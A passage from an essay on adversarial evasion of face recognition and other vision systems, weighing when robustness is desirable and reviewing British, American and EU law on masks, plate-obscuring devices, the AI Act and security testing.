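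Zhang and colleagues advise the field to stop promising complete prevention. They would judge a tool by how hard it is for the other side to defeat, how well it lets the owner choose who may use a picture, and what evidence of misuse it leaves. On this view, even an alteration that a company detects can be useful. *Data Leverage* (2020) points out that if a company finds and deletes altered data, the result is much the same as if the owners had withheld it. For photographs, that may be all the owner wanted, provided the company deletes them and doesn't keep a list of who sent them.

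The survey predicts that tools for evading surveillance will keep working in some form for as long as developers train models with gradients, because these models will always respond to details that people ignore. If this is right, the vision systems in cars will never be fully secure against similar attacks either.

### The case for robust surveillance

Many of the reasons to make vision systems robust are unrelated to surveillance. Passengers in an automated car need it to recognize stop signs that strangers have tampered with, and phone owners don't want a thief to unlock their phones by wearing printed glasses. Robust detectors also protect people who wear adversarial clothes. Someone who wears a patterned hoodie to avoid a street camera may later cross in front of an automated car, which must detect them to stop. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* argues that a robust model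 is also more likely to rely on features that people would consider relevant, which could make it more trustworthy even when nobody attacks it.

Evasion can also harm people who had no part in it. Wenger and colleagues describe a criminal whose disguise makes the software mistake them for somebody else. If the police arrest that person, the disguise has harmed them and perhaps the criminal's victims. The risk of misidentification is greatest with deliberate impersonation, but ordinary disguises may also create it.

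Wanted suspects have at least as much reason to hide as protesters do. Wenger and colleagues take the need for protection from face recognition seriously, but they accept that police can use it to find wanted criminals and lost children. A tool that anyone can buy will sometimes help someone whom most of its other users would want the police to catch.

This leads to an argument about who should decide when the police may identify someone. An evasion tool lets each wearer make that decision for herself. A peaceful protester may think this is right, but a man wanted for rape gets the same choice. An elected body can listen to the police and the people they watch, allow searches for some crimes and forbid them for others, and change rules that work badly.

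Critics of surveillance often prefer legal limits too. Smart (2021), in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, argues that a ban on particular uses of face recognition would make evading them unnecessary. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues regard legislation as the only hope for people whose photographs companies have already collected. Legal limits also protect people who can't afford special clothes or don't know that they need them.

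The argument is much weaker in the case that Albert and colleagues describe, where a state uses cameras to suppress dissent. People there can't vote to remove the cameras. Even in a democracy, a majority may support surveillance whose mistakes mostly harm a minority, and a protester who needs protection now can't wait for parliament to act.

### What the police figures show

The Croydon pilot gives some idea of what the public could lose if wanted people learned to evade cameras. It consisted of 24 operations on the high street between October 2025 and March 2026. Those arrested included a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been wanted for more than 20 years in connection with an assault. Another 37 arrests were for breaches of court conditions, such as those imposed on sex offenders.

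The Metropolitan Police also report that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. They give no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests would take about 100 hours of operation, or roughly 2% of the six months. The arrests may have removed some frequent offenders, and the cameras may have deterred others, but it would be surprising if cameras that were nearly always off caused the whole reduction.

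The arrests themselves are stronger evidence, but Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, objects that the figures leave out the many hours officers spend on each arrest. Without knowing those hours, nobody can tell whether the same officers would have found more suspects by ordinary methods. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* also cites research that found no clear evidence of benefits in police trials.

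More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and the police recorded one false alert. That rate is very low, but false alerts may affect some groups more than others. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the system falsely flagged ten people across London in the year to September 2025, and eight of them were black. Ten cases are few, and interpreting them would also require knowing how many black people passed the cameras and how many were on the watchlists.

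The police say that no false alert from live face recognition has ever led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch says that face recognition has led to false arrests in London. Both may be right, since the police statement covers only live recognition. A false alert can be unpleasant even without an arrest. According to LBC's *‘Incredible’ pilot of fixed facial recognition cameras leads to arrest of woman*, the cameras mistook Shaun Thompson, the campaigner stopped near London Bridge, for his brother. He wasn't trying to fool the software, and a defence against printed patterns might not have helped him.

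The published figures do not include how many wanted people walked past without triggering an alert, or how many of them had tried to hide. The figures show that face recognition can help the police find people, but not how many more people the police would find with a system that was harder to fool.

### Judging robustness by its use

One way out of the conflict is to stop treating robustness as good or bad in general. Raff and colleagues already recommend a risk assessment before anyone pays for a robust model. They are concerned with costs to the deployer, but the assessment could include the people the system watches:

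| System | What happens if someone fools it | What happens if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector in a car | The car may hit someone | Pedestrians are safer |
| Face check on a phone | A thief may read the owner's messages | The owner's data is safer |
| Police search for violent suspects | A suspect may escape | The police catch more suspects, but passers-by can't opt out |
| Cameras that record who attends a protest | The state loses a record | Protesters may face reprisals |
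| Customer tracking in a shop | The shop loses some data | The shop can follow people who object |

The case for defending the car and the phone is strong. It is hard to see why an outside researcher should help a state record protesters. Police searches for violent suspects are the difficult case because the answer depends on the watchlist, the rate of false alerts and whether anyone independent checks them.

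The assessment helps a company decide what to build into its own product, but it doesn't help keep a published method out of someone else's. A surveillance company can read about PBCAT as easily as a carmaker can. *DVERGE*, one of the papers in the impact-statement study, notes that no method for improving robustness works only in beneficial applications.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues want laws against invasive face recognition, yet they released code that a company could use to defeat the photo-altering programs Fawkes and LowKey. They justify this by arguing that the programs could make people less safe, by persuading them to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Keeping the code secret would have done little good, since a company could also defeat the programs just by waiting for better models.

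Licences might restrict some users. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes attack code that its developers plan to release under a "responsible usage license", and the developers of a defence could forbid its use in mass surveillance. A company that fears a lawsuit might comply, but a secret police force probably wouldn't, and anyone can write new code from a published method.

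### Vendors that refuse to help

Albert and colleagues propose that vendors turn away clients with poor human rights records and refuse to harden systems against people resisting abuse, such as protesters under an authoritarian government. Refusing sales has a precedent. Smart notes that in June 2020 several large companies stopped selling face recognition to the police, under pressure from researchers, protesters and their own employees.

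A vendor's refusal matters most if the client needs something only that vendor can supply, such as engineers, private training data or regular updates, and much less if a rival offers the same service. In Albert and colleagues' own scenario, the state uses a toolkit that Baidu has already released, so no vendor has a chance to refuse. A vendor might also have to withhold ordinary updates, because they too can defeat disguises.

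The other proposals come from the debate about commercial spyware, software that governments buy to break into phones. Vendors would commit to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, investigate how clients use their products, publish what they find and offer a remedy to people who were harmed. Their products would log how clients use them, and could shut down automatically after misuse or an attempt to modify them.

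Such controls could work for a service that runs on the vendor's computers. They would do little for open-source software, because the user can delete the code that keeps the log or shuts the program down. Albert and colleagues want the log to record the nature of attacks on the system, but at a protest that could amount to a list of people who tried to hide. To reduce this danger, the log would have to leave out faces and go to an independent body, not to the client.

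Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary measures have not reliably prevented serious abuses of spyware. A vendor that follows the rules may lose customers to one that doesn't. These measures are still useful against a less determined client, such as a city council that would change its plans to avoid explaining them in public.

### Stopping impersonation but not dodging

For face recognition, a deployer could try to prevent impersonation while leaving people free to dodge recognition. This would protect phone owners and innocent people whom an impersonator might incriminate. Leaving people free to evade detection would not suit a car's detector, because its designer has to prevent it from missing pedestrians.

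The idea is technically possible because the two attacks have to move the wearer's numbers by different amounts. Suppose a disguise moves them a distance m. Let d₁ be the distance from the wearer's undisguised face to her own stored picture, d₂ the distance to another person's picture, and τ the greatest distance that counts as a match. Then

dodging requires m > τ − d₁

impersonation requires m ≥ d₂ − τ

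These are the smallest movements that could work, if the disguise pushes the numbers in exactly the right direction. Suppose d₁ is 0.6 and d₂ is 1.4:

| Match threshold τ | Movement needed to dodge | Movement needed to impersonate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | More than 0.2 | At least 0.6 |
| 1.1 | More than 0.5 | At least 0.3 |

Suppose a defence prevents any printed pattern from moving the numbers by more than 0.4. With the threshold at 0.8, the wearer can't impersonate the other person but may still be able to dodge. With the threshold at 1.1, she can't dodge but may be able to impersonate the other person. The same defence can therefore protect either the evader or the person she might be mistaken for, depending on where the deployer sets the threshold.

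A police force that wants to stop dodging could use the published defence and loosen the threshold. This would cause more false matches among passers-by. That may discourage a force that has to answer for its mistakes, but a government that doesn't mind stopping innocent people has less reason to hold back.

Defences that depend on a car's own equipment are easier to keep out of surveillance systems than published training methods, which a police force can copy for free. A carmaker that relies on a laser scanner, for example, can protect pedestrians without making street cameras harder to fool. A police force could fit scanners to lampposts too, but it would have to buy and maintain each one.

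## What the law permits and requires

Legislators were thinking of masks, hidden number plates or computer break-ins when they wrote most of the rules that now apply to evasion tools. Few of those rules make clear whether fooling only a machine counts as concealment.

### Face coverings in Britain

The police in England and Wales have two sets of powers over face coverings. The older set is in section 60AA of the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994*. An inspector who expects offences in an area can authorise officers there to make a person remove any item that the officers reasonably believe the person is wearing "wholly or mainly" to conceal their identity. Wearing the item is not an offence, but refusing to remove it carries up to a month in prison, a fine of up to £1,000, or both.

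The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes how protesters can get around this power by taking off a mask when told to, then putting it back on in another part of the crowd. Section 157 of the new Act, in force since 29 June 2026, therefore makes it an offence to wear or use an item that conceals a person's identity. It applies only in public places within an area that an inspector has designated because a protest there is likely to involve offences or has already done so. A designation lasts up to 24 hours, and a superintendent can extend it by another 24. The maximum penalty is the same as under the older law.

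People who cover their faces for health, religious or work reasons have a defence, but they must prove it. The civil liberties group Liberty warns in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that the defence applies only after an arrest or when prosecutors decide on a charge, so the police can still arrest someone in a medical mask.

Police forces soon used the power. Kent Police designated a large part of Dover for 24 hours from 25 July. UKNIP's *Police introduce new face-covering powers at protests across three UK cities* reports their use in Newcastle, Tamworth and Portsmouth on 12 September. Officers in Portsmouth arrested a 76-year-old man wearing what looked like a burqa, reportedly the first arrest under the new power, according to UKNIP's *Man, 76, Arrested For ‘Covering Face Amid Mask Ban’ At Portsmouth Protest*. The Metropolitan Police designated an area of London on 25 October, according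 to Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday’s Events* (2026).

The two laws would probably treat adversarial glasses differently. Section 60AA depends on the purpose for which the officer believes someone is wearing an item. If a woman says she wears printed glasses to defeat face recognition, the officer has good grounds to order her to remove them, whether or not they work. Section 157 depends on whether the item "conceals" the wearer's identity, and the Act does not specify from whom.

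Someone whose friends would recognise her at once has not concealed her identity in the ordinary sense of the word. On that reading, section 157 would not cover a patterned shirt or a clear lens that reflects infrared light. The case for covering a shirt that only defeats a person detector is even weaker, because such a detector doesn't identify anyone. If courts counted concealment from software, the same glasses could be legal in front of one camera and illegal in front of the next, depending on the model and match threshold. That is a good reason to expect courts to count only concealment from people, but the wording doesn't rule out the wider reading.

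Human rights law limits these powers. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025) cites European guidelines against routine bans on face coverings where there is no evidence of imminent violence. UN experts also hold that the right to privacy includes taking part in protests anonymously. Whetton doubts that mass arrests for masks would be proportionate, because British protests rarely turn violent. Of nearly 500 arrests at one large demonstration in October 2025, only one was for common assault.

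### Mask laws in the United States and elsewhere

ICNL's *Anti-Mask Laws in the United States* (2025), a database kept by a non-profit legal centre, lists 23 states and Washington, D.C., that restrict face coverings in public. Some ban masks generally, with exceptions such as holiday costumes. Others ban them only if the wearer has a particular intent, such as to intimidate, or commits a crime.

Anti-mask laws are often much older than face recognition. New York passed its original law in 1845 to put down a revolt by tenant farmers who hid their faces, according to the ACLU's *America's Mask Bans in the Age of Face Recognition Surveillance*. Several southern states passed theirs around 1950, largely in response to the Ku Klux Klan. The wording varies widely, and small differences matter for evasion tools. The last column gives a likely reading of each law, not a court's ruling.

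| State | What the law covers | Would it cover a patterned shirt or clear infrared lenses? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | A mask, hood or device that hides a "substantial portion of the face", worn to conceal identity | Very unlikely |
| West Virginia | A mask, hood or device that covers "any portion of the face" so as to conceal identity | Shirt no, lenses unlikely |
| North Carolina | A mask, hood or device that disguises the "person, face or voice" so as to conceal identity | Arguable |
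| Louisiana | A mask or disguise meant to hide identity or prevent the wearer from being "readily recognized" | Arguable |
| New York, since 2025 | A mask or other means of obscuring the face while committing or fleeing certain crimes | Only if it obscures the face during such a crime |

Virginia has one of the harshest penalties, making it a felony to violate its mask law, *Prohibition of wearing of masks in certain places; exceptions; penalty*. But the law concerns masks that cover a substantial portion of the face, and printed glasses frames, which cover only a small part, would hardly meet that test. A separate section in a chapter on police conduct, *Prohibition on wearing of facial coverings; penalty*, covers only "opaque" items. The general mask law doesn't contain that word, but lenses that leave the eyes visible would add little to what the frames hide.

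Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Wearing masks, hoods or face coverings*, a covering over a portion of the face, such as glasses frames, counts only if it also conceals the wearer's identity. This again raises the question of whom the covering has to fool. North Carolina's law raises a different problem because it applies to a disguised "person" as well as a disguised face. According to Ryan's *House Bill 237* (2024), the state also narrowed its health exemption that year to medical or surgical masks worn to prevent the spread of disease, and the wearer must remove the mask if an officer asks.

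Louisiana's wording may fit adversarial clothing best, since makers design such clothing to prevent recognition. A defendant could reply that someone with an uncovered face and a brightly patterned sweater is easy to recognise. American courts often resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

Some places have wider rules on covering the face. Hong Kong's 2019 regulation, made during the pro-democracy protests, defines a facial covering as any article that covers all or part of the face, and expressly includes paint. It bans people at many kinds of public gathering from wearing coverings likely to prevent identification. The hand-painted chevrons that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested would count as a covering, even though they leave the shape of the face visible. France also made it an offence in 2019 to conceal all or part of the face without a legitimate reason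 at a demonstration where disorder occurs or is likely.

### Number plates

Drivers have less freedom to evade computer vision. Florida's 2025 law defines a license plate obscuring device partly by its effect on cameras (Florida Senate, *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties*, 2025). The definition covers any manual, electronic or mechanical device designed or adapted for a vehicle to interfere with the "legibility, angular visibility, or detectability" of the plate's main features, or with the ability to record them. A device can meet this definition even if a person can still read the plate.

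The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) made it a crime to buy or possess a device for obscuring a licence plate, punishable by up to 60 days in jail. Making or selling one carries up to a year, and using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it carries up to five years. The law thus punishes sellers more heavily than buyers, whereas mask laws punish the wearer. The bill also changed obscuring a plate from a non-criminal traffic infraction to a misdemeanour.

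The law took effect on 1 October 2025 and immediately caused confusion about whether it banned ordinary decorative frames. Jacksonville Today's *The hubbub over license plate frames in Florida* (2025) reports that the state's highway safety department explained how police should enforce the law after an outcry on social media. Kerner (2025) sent that guidance, *Obscured License Plates*, to every police agency in the state. The City of Weston reassured residents that the rules don't ban all frames. The city also quotes a related provision on attaching reflective matter, illuminated devices or sprays, which would cover infrared lamps aimed at a plate reader's camera.

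Suppose a driver mounts a computed pattern next to the car's number plate, so that people can read the number but software can't find it. In Florida this would probably be an offence, because the pattern interferes with the plate's detectability. British regulations from 2001 forbid treating a plate in a way that makes it harder to read by eye or prevents a "true photographic image". The pattern might escape that rule, since the driver hasn't treated the plate itself and a photograph would still show it accurately.

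The patterned Toyota that drove past a Flock camera in Las Vegas is a harder case. If a system has to detect a car before it reads the plate, a wrap that prevents detection also stops it from recording the number. But Florida's definition requires a device intended to interfere with the plate, and a vinyl wrap may not be a "mechanical" device.

The justification for plate laws doesn't carry over easily to clothes. The state requires drivers to display a plate so that others can identify the vehicle, but a pedestrian in Britain or the United States generally has no duty to be identifiable while walking down the street.

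### The duty to resist adversarial examples

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is the most direct rule for makers of vision systems. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical measures must include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

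The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A police force that deploys the system must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. The instructions must state how accurate and robust the system is, but the Act doesn't require the provider to give this information to the people the system films.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a provider's defensive measures to suit the circumstances and risks, but it sets no minimum score and does not require adversarial training or a certified defence. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could eventually make the duty more specific.

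The same article also requires resilience to errors and faults that arise in ordinary use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial and natural changes to a model's input. A provider has to consider both natural changes, such as a winter scarf that happens to confuse a face recognition system, and adversarial ones, such as a snood printed with a pattern computed to defeat it.

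The article can apply whatever the motive of the person who causes the mistake, so it can cover both a traffic-control camera that detects pedestrians and a police system that searches for faces. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

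| System | Does Article 15 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that serves as a safety component in road traffic control | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Police face search, where the law permits it | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside approval | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Pedestrian detector in a car | Not directly: EU vehicle law sets the requirements | – |
| Face check that unlocks a phone | Normally no | – |

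Surprisingly, the Act fully covers police face search, where the case for robustness is most disputed, but not the cars and phones in the last two rows, where the case is strongest. It leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules, which have their own cybersecurity requirements, and requires the Commission to take the high-risk standards into account when it adds to those rules. It also excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as those that unlock phones.

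A provider could argue that Article 15 requires less protection against dodging than against impersonation, because the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An impersonator can cause the police to stop an innocent person, while someone who dodges a camera at a peaceful march endangers nobody. This argument is weaker for a system meant to find a kidnapper, and a provider that sells one product for both purposes will probably defend it against both attacks.

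### Limits on live face recognition

The Act also restricts what the police may do with a robust system. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned live face recognition by the police in public places, with three exceptions. The police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The country must have passed a law allowing this use. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

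Suppose the police in an EU country get permission to search a railway station for a kidnapped child. Article 15 would require the system's provider to have considered whether the kidnapper could defeat it with printed glasses. Every other traveller would find the system equally hard to fool. The law protects them by allowing the police to look only for the person named in the permission, but it does nothing to preserve their ability to evade the system.

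The ban covers only live recognition, so the protection is weaker for recorded video. The police may search stored footage for a suspect if they obtain approval within 48 hours, but untargeted searches with no link to a crime remain illegal. Someone who evades a live camera may therefore still be found later with newer software.

Legal limits also work only if the authorities obey them. Whetton writes that Hungary, an EU member, used face recognition to target people who attended Budapest Pride in 2025. Russia used it to track down a peaceful protester, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

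The AI Act doesn't bind the Metropolitan Police, because Britain is outside the EU. Its ban on live recognition also doesn't cover a shop that scans its customers for its own purposes, although EU data protection law tightly restricts such scanning.

### Testing someone else's system

Researchers who attack a public model on their own computers face little risk from computer-misuse law. The risk grows when they query a company's service, extract software from a camera or show a pattern to a camera in use.

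The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user's authorisation allows. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that although he had broken the rules on using the database, he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to open those records.

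A researcher with a valid account who breaks a terms-of-service ban on adversarial testing probably doesn't commit this offence either. But the court left open how far contract terms can define authorisation. The company can still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may reach further. It covers unauthorised acts in relation to a computer that are intended to impair a program or the reliability of data, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. In 2006 the High Court considered the case of a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails, and held that a company's implied consent to receive email doesn't extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor might argue by analogy that a camera's owner consents to filming passers-by but not to a pattern meant to corrupt its records. That argument would stretch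 a computer law to cover clothing, but if it succeeded, ordinary wearers as well as researchers could face prosecution.

Taking a detector out of a camera, as the noRecognition project did, can also involve copyright law if the software is locked. The United States has an exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. The Copyright Office reviews this exemption every three years and renewed it in 2024, but it doesn't excuse breaches of other laws or contracts.

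Tests on the road carry a more obvious risk. In England and Wales, anyone who intentionally interferes with a traffic sign in an obviously dangerous way can go to prison for up to seven years. The law applies whether a sticker on the sign is meant to fool a person or a machine. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by putting up their own signs on the roof of a parking structure.

Some governments protect good-faith security research. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the computer fraud law against people who test a system solely to find or fix a security flaw and take care to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing or states from bringing charges under their own laws. Portugal went further in December 2025 and added an exemption to its cybercrime law, with conditions that include promptly reporting flaws to the system's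 owner. Britain passed its Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without such a defence, and ministers were still considering one in December 2025.

These protections suit researchers who want to help the vendor. The American policy requires researchers to use what they learn primarily to improve the security or safety of the type of system they tested, or of its users. A researcher who reports that a car misses stop signs clearly meets that condition. One who finds a weakness in a police camera and prints hoodies that exploit it is helping the people the camera films, who are not its users in the usual sense.

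### Whom the rules favour

Taken together, the rules favour deployers. A vendor can test and strengthen its own product without anyone's permission, and in the EU it will soon have to do so for high-risk uses. An outside tester is legally safest reporting the findings to the vendor. People under surveillance may wear adversarial clothing in most places and situations, but they have no legal right to a system that the clothing can fool. Their main legal protection is the limit on what the deployer may search for, which is much stricter in the EU than in Britain or most of the United States.

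The imbalance is greatest at protests. In September 2026, after disorder in Dover and Portsmouth, the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, urged the police to make full use of face recognition and of bans on face coverings, according to Eastern Eye's *Shabana Mahmood tells police to crack down on far-right, anti-migrant protests* (2026). Where the police use both, a protester has to show her face to cameras that may identify her. A patterned shirt may still be legal, but it would do little to prevent face recognition.

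Anti-surveillance clothing may stay legal only as long as it works badly. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, told the Guardian that if such clothes "genuinely proved effective", the issue would soon become political and they could be banned, The Week reports. Vollebak doesn't currently make such clothing, according to Ynet, so Tidball has less reason to exaggerate how well it works than the companies that do. But he is predicting what a government might do and cites no actual proposal.

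A government that wanted to ban anti-surveillance clothing could start from Florida's license plate law, which covers interference with detection and punishes possession and sale. Infrared lamps would be easier to ban than printed patterns, because a legislator could describe them without mentioning any particular software. Urban Privacy, for example, sells a coat with lamps in its hood that are meant to disrupt night-vision cameras. If a ban on prints covered any pattern that fools a detector, a shirt could become illegal when the police installed a new model, and some ordinary prints might be illegal because they happened to fool it. A ban based on the wearer's purpose would require the police to prove why the person chose the garment.

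A ban could also conflict with freedom of expression, since some people wear these clothes to protest surveillance. In a case Whetton describes, Russia convicted a woman for wearing a green balaclava in a solo protest in support of the punk group Pussy Riot. The European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction violated her freedom of expression, and criticised the Russian courts for ignoring what the balaclava symbolised.
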